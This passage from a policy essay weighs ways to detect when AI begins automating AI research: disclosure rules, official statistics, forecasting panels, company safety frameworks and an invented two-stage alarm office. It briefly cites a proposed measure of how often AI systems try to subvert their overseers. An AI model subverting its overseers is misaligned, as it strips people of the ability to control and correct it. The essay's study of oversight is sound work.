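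The California and New York laws may not cover some models, because they apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in December that most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below that threshold. California's Department of Technology has to recommend updates to the definition of which models are covered by January 2027, but the legislature would still have to adopt them.

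Congress was considering stronger measures in December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published that month by the AI policy newsletter Transformer, compares three proposals that would each create a Commerce Department regulator with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before release, which would do little to reveal a system that a company kept for its own research. The draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies. That would cut the publication delay more than any state law does, but most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also set up model evaluations.

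### Publishing on a fixed calendar

Ajeya Cotra has proposed a simpler rule, under which each company would publish its highest internal benchmark score every three months, whether or not it had released the model. *Beyond benchmarks*, which Mogensen and Stockton wrote for the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, describes the proposal. If companies had a month to compile the figures, the public would learn of a change one to four months after it showed up in the scores.

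Because benchmarks become less useful over time, Cotra would also like companies to publish the share of code changes that AI both mostly wrote and mostly reviewed. That figure is harder to inflate by accident than the share of code AI writes, because it includes only work that people have largely stopped checking.

Companies may refuse to publish such figures for fear of helping rivals. Cotra proposes that a third party collect each company's numbers and publish one figure for the industry. But an average can hide a jump at one company. Suppose four companies report that AI does 10, 12, 14 and 16 percent of their research unaided, an average of 13 percent, and the next quarter the average is 20 percent. Every company may have gained seven points, or three may have stayed the same while the fourth jumped from 16 to 44, which would be more alarming.

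Publishing the highest figure as well would solve that problem but would make the leader easy to identify. Cotra doubts that even an average would protect anyone, because there are so few companies that people could guess the individual figures. Each company could also subtract its own number from the total to get the combined figure for the others. Pooling therefore hides the most useful detail and protects confidentiality only weakly, but it would still be better than the present arrangement, in which companies choose what to disclose and when.

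Governments could instead collect the figures in confidence, much as central banks collect data from commercial banks. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan and colleagues recommend this for four measures, including the capital share of research spending and how often AI systems try to subvert their overseers. They suggest industry-wide totals might be enough.

Cotra prefers publication because nobody yet knows which indicators matter, and working that out takes open scientific argument. A small agency without enough technical staff might misread the evidence, or read it correctly and fail to convince anyone. She compares letting only government see the evidence to a pandemic in which only governments could see the infection data. Her argument is strong for measures that are still experimental, but weaker for details such as the design of a training run, which a rival could copy and the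 public doesn't need.

### Better official statistics

Better economic data would help only modestly. Most of the scatter in quarterly productivity growth comes from real swings in the economy, which better surveys can't remove. Even if statisticians could cut the scatter from 3.6 points to 3, the average wait to detect a one-point rise would fall only from nearly seven years to a little under six.

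Statistical agencies might do more by surveying AI companies directly. When they promise confidentiality, American law generally bars them from sharing the answers for use in enforcement, so a company would have less to fear from them than from a regulator. But agencies withhold totals that would reveal a single firm's answers, and with only a handful of leading developers, they might have to withhold nearly everything.

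The cheapest improvement is to keep existing surveys running. A law that funded the main ones through a government shutdown would prevent another gap like the one in October 2025.

### Who makes the call

A dating committee like NBER's would give people a date they could trust and a record for testing faster methods, but it would not speed up recognition, because it waits on purpose. NBER's committee has a definition of recession, a familiar set of public statistics and decades of practice. A committee for AI would have to publish its definition and list of indicators before the event, or its members would argue about both during it. Its members would also need confidential company data, so they could not fully explain their decision.

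A formula removes the delay in declaring a transition, but nobody can fit one to past AI transitions because there have been none. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest concrete triggers for rethinking policy, such as AI systems that can finish software projects that take several weeks on their own, or AI substantially automating more than 50 percent of AI research. They argue that annual reviews would be too slow if transformative capabilities arrive in the late 2020s.

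The 50 percent trigger shows how quickly a distant threshold can become close. At Anthropic, the share of research work that AI completed with only high-level supervision had reached 26 percent by August 2026, after rising an average of five points a month since March. At that pace it would pass 50 percent around January 2027. Anthropic's measure may not match what Sarma and colleagues meant by "substantially automated", and the trigger would be useless until somebody settled which measure to use.

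Forecasting panels can give probabilities before the evidence is conclusive. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and skilled forecasters for detailed predictions six months, one year and five years ahead. One question is whether companies will report slower hiring because of AI. Organizers can later check the predictions against what happened. Cotra thinks this may be the most flexible forecasting tool available. Panels shorten the wait for a signal by drawing on evidence that no single data series contains. However, forecasters take in news gradually, as the recession record showed, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has few resolved forecasts with which to judge anyone's accuracy.

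The fourth option, a body named in a contract, existed on paper as the expert panel that was to check any declaration of artificial general intelligence (AGI) by OpenAI. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel confirmed AGI. If the panel did so before 2030, Microsoft would also lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service would last only until AGI.

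The panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration. If OpenAI had reached the threshold and kept quiet, the panel could not have started an inquiry. It could therefore check a false declaration but had no power to speed up a true one.

Most of the reasons for having the panel no longer apply. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April 2026, OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of revenue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, and it can sell its products through any cloud provider. The announcement mentions neither the panel nor the rights to research methods, so the provision on those rights may survive in the contract. The two companies had set up the arrangement to serve their business and dropped most of it six months later, when it no longer did. A public warning system needs a body that the companies it monitors can't abolish by agreement.

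### What an alarm sets off

The right threshold for an indicator depends on what crossing it triggers. In Sahm's plan for recessions, the government would send households a lump sum as soon as the unemployment rule signaled a recession. The first year's payments would total about 0.7 percent of GDP, and any later payments would depend on how unemployment changed. The government would not have to wait for the committee or the legislature to act, and it could stop after one round.

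The government couldn't take back the first round of payments. If the plan had been law when the rule gave its false alarm in July 2024, the government would have sent out about $200 billion while the economy was still growing. Some economists would accept that risk, because sending money to households in a mild slowdown isn't wasteful the way a pointless shutdown would be.

In their safety frameworks, by contrast, AI companies write their own thresholds, measure themselves against them, and can rewrite them. Some thresholds also have a lag built in. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, AI reached the most serious level of self-improvement if it could either outperform every human scientist as a research agent or, for several months, produce new generations of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If "several" meant four, the company could have made twenty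 months of progress at the 2024 pace before the second test was met. The framework called for a halt to further development at that level until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.

The companies also judge themselves by different evidence. Anthropic based its 2026 judgment on an estimate of how much AI had sped up its progress. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the safety document it published with the model, includes a test of research debugging. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite the card in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* for the finding that the model fails some problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. An outsider can't use one company's result to check the other's, because a speed estimate can miss a model that is about to take over research, and a company may already have sped up a great deal with a model that still fails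 some debugging problems.

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed in November that companies agree on shared limits and put safeguards in place before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Such a rule would apply before a threshold is reached, so it would avoid the recognition lag if the measure is sound. Getting rivals to sign is harder. A plan for OpenAI and Anthropic to probe each other's models fell through after reaching the contract stage (Ehsan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*).

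### A two-stage design

Tests that raise an alarm sooner also raise more false alarms, so institutions could use both a sensitive test and a strict one, with different consequences for each. A running-sum test that allows one false alarm every five years detects a three-point rise in national growth after about 10 months on average, while one that allows one false alarm per century takes about 26 months. If the first alarm starts only cheap preparations, a government gains about 16 months to prepare.

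There would be about five false alarms for each real one. If each alarm cost $100 million in auditors and emergency planning, the five false ones would cost $500 million over 25 years. If each instead triggered payments on the scale of Sahm's plan, the five would cost about $1 trillion.

For research automation, an invented version might work as follows. A small technical office follows two gauges at each leading company:

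- the share of research work that AI does with only high-level supervision, as the company reports it, with a threshold of 50 percent
- the pace of progress on secret tests that outside evaluators run, with a threshold of 1.3 times the average pace of a fixed earlier period

Companies report every quarter. If one gauge crosses its threshold, the company has to report monthly. If both do, the office raises a provisional alarm, which places auditors inside the company and activates emergency planning. The alarm lapses after six months unless the office publishes reasons to renew it. A separate committee, with access to unredacted data, later decides whether a turning point occurred and when. Lasting restrictions require the committee to find that one did.

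Suppose a company loosens its definition of "high-level supervision" in spring 2028, and its reported share jumps from 38 to 55 percent. The company starts reporting monthly. In May its new model does very well on the secret tests because some of the questions have leaked into its training data, and the measured pace is 1.5. The office raises the alarm in June. Auditors then test the model on fresh questions and measure a pace of 1.1, and they recalculate the share under the old definition as 41 percent. In August the office withdraws the alarm and publishes what went wrong.

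The alarm has taken up two months of auditors' time and led to some frightening headlines. The committee records that no turning point occurred, so the episode counts as a false alarm whenever anyone tests the office's rule. If the alarm had automatically stopped the company's research, a leaked test would have put the company two months behind its competitors.

In the scenario with a real transition, a company hands all of its research to AI on 1 January 2030, and progress then accelerates as in Chan, Winter and colleagues' 17-month calculation.

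| Date | What the office learns | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2029 | AI did 52 percent of research in the third quarter | Monthly reports begin |
| 15 February 2030 | AI did 97 percent in January, and the pace is 1.1 | No alarm, because only one gauge has crossed |
| 15 June 2030 | The pace reached 1.4 in May | Provisional alarm |
| 1 March 2031 | The full record | The committee dates the turning point to January 2030 |

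In February the office knows that AI is doing nearly all the research, but it does nothing because the rule requires both gauges. If the rule also raised the alarm whenever AI's share of the research passed 90 percent, the alarm would come four months earlier, leaving about 15 months instead of 11 before progress was ten times as fast. This override would rely on one number from the company, so auditors would have to check that number immediately.

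The second flaw is that the committee may be too slow. NBER's committee takes about fourteen months to announce a trough, and by then progress would be running at four times its original pace, with three months left. The office therefore needs one strong power that expires quickly, such as a 30-day freeze on any increase in the computing used for automated research, during which the committee must give a preliminary answer. A committee can act faster when the evidence is extreme, as NBER's did when it announced the 2020 recession in four months. Chan, Winter and colleagues suggest working out in advance, with data center operators, how to pause particular research workloads. Without that preparation, arranging the freeze might take more than 30 days.

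Real pace readings would also be noisier than these. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up had a wide margin of error even after a year of data, so a reading of 1.4 based on five months could easily be noise. The alarm might come in April or in September. A higher threshold would make it more reliable but use up more of the 17 months.

### Objections

Political pressure is the most familiar danger. President Trump fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics on the day of a bad jobs report, and an AI office's numbers would be worth far more to some companies than a jobs report is to any politician. Chan, Winter and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow every company but a favorite. Publishing the thresholds in advance would make such favoritism visible, and fixed terms would make officials harder to fire. New York charges large developers for the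 cost of its oversight office. This protects the office from budget cuts but could make it reluctant to offend the companies that pay for it. A private committee like NBER's is safer from presidential pressure but has no power to demand data.

Companies could game the measures, as the letter Z example showed for perplexity. Using measures from different sources helps, because a company would have to mislead both its own reporting staff and the outside evaluators. Legal penalties help less. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, or 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a company counts as large, and at most $3 million after that. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies may also avoid measuring automation at all, for fear of how regulators or the public would react. A company can't disclose a figure it never collects, so a reporting law has to require the measurement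 as well as the disclosure.

Confidentiality is partly a real concern and partly an excuse. California and New York let companies redact trade secrets from what they publish, provided they describe what they removed, justify it and keep the original for five years. An office could go further and publish ranges, such as "between 40 and 60 percent", from which competitors would learn little. Some secrecy would remain, and so would some of the delay that Cotra worries about.

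The response to an alarm can also change what the alarm measures, as when the Federal Reserve's rate cuts made Wright's formula stop signaling a recession in 2008. Similarly, a freeze on computing would slow research and push the pace gauge below 1.3, and a careless rule would then cancel the alarm because the freeze was working. Before withdrawing the alarm, the office should have to show that the gauge would stay below 1.3 without the freeze.

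Alarm fatigue is another problem, since officials may ignore a sixth alarm after five false ones. Keeping the early response small helps, because people resent a false alarm mostly for what it made them do. Publishing an account of each mistake, as the invented office did in August 2028, also helps. But an office whose alarms have all been false will still find it harder to get its 30-day freeze when it needs one. It could run drills between alarms so that at least the auditors, data center operators and committee have practiced the steps.
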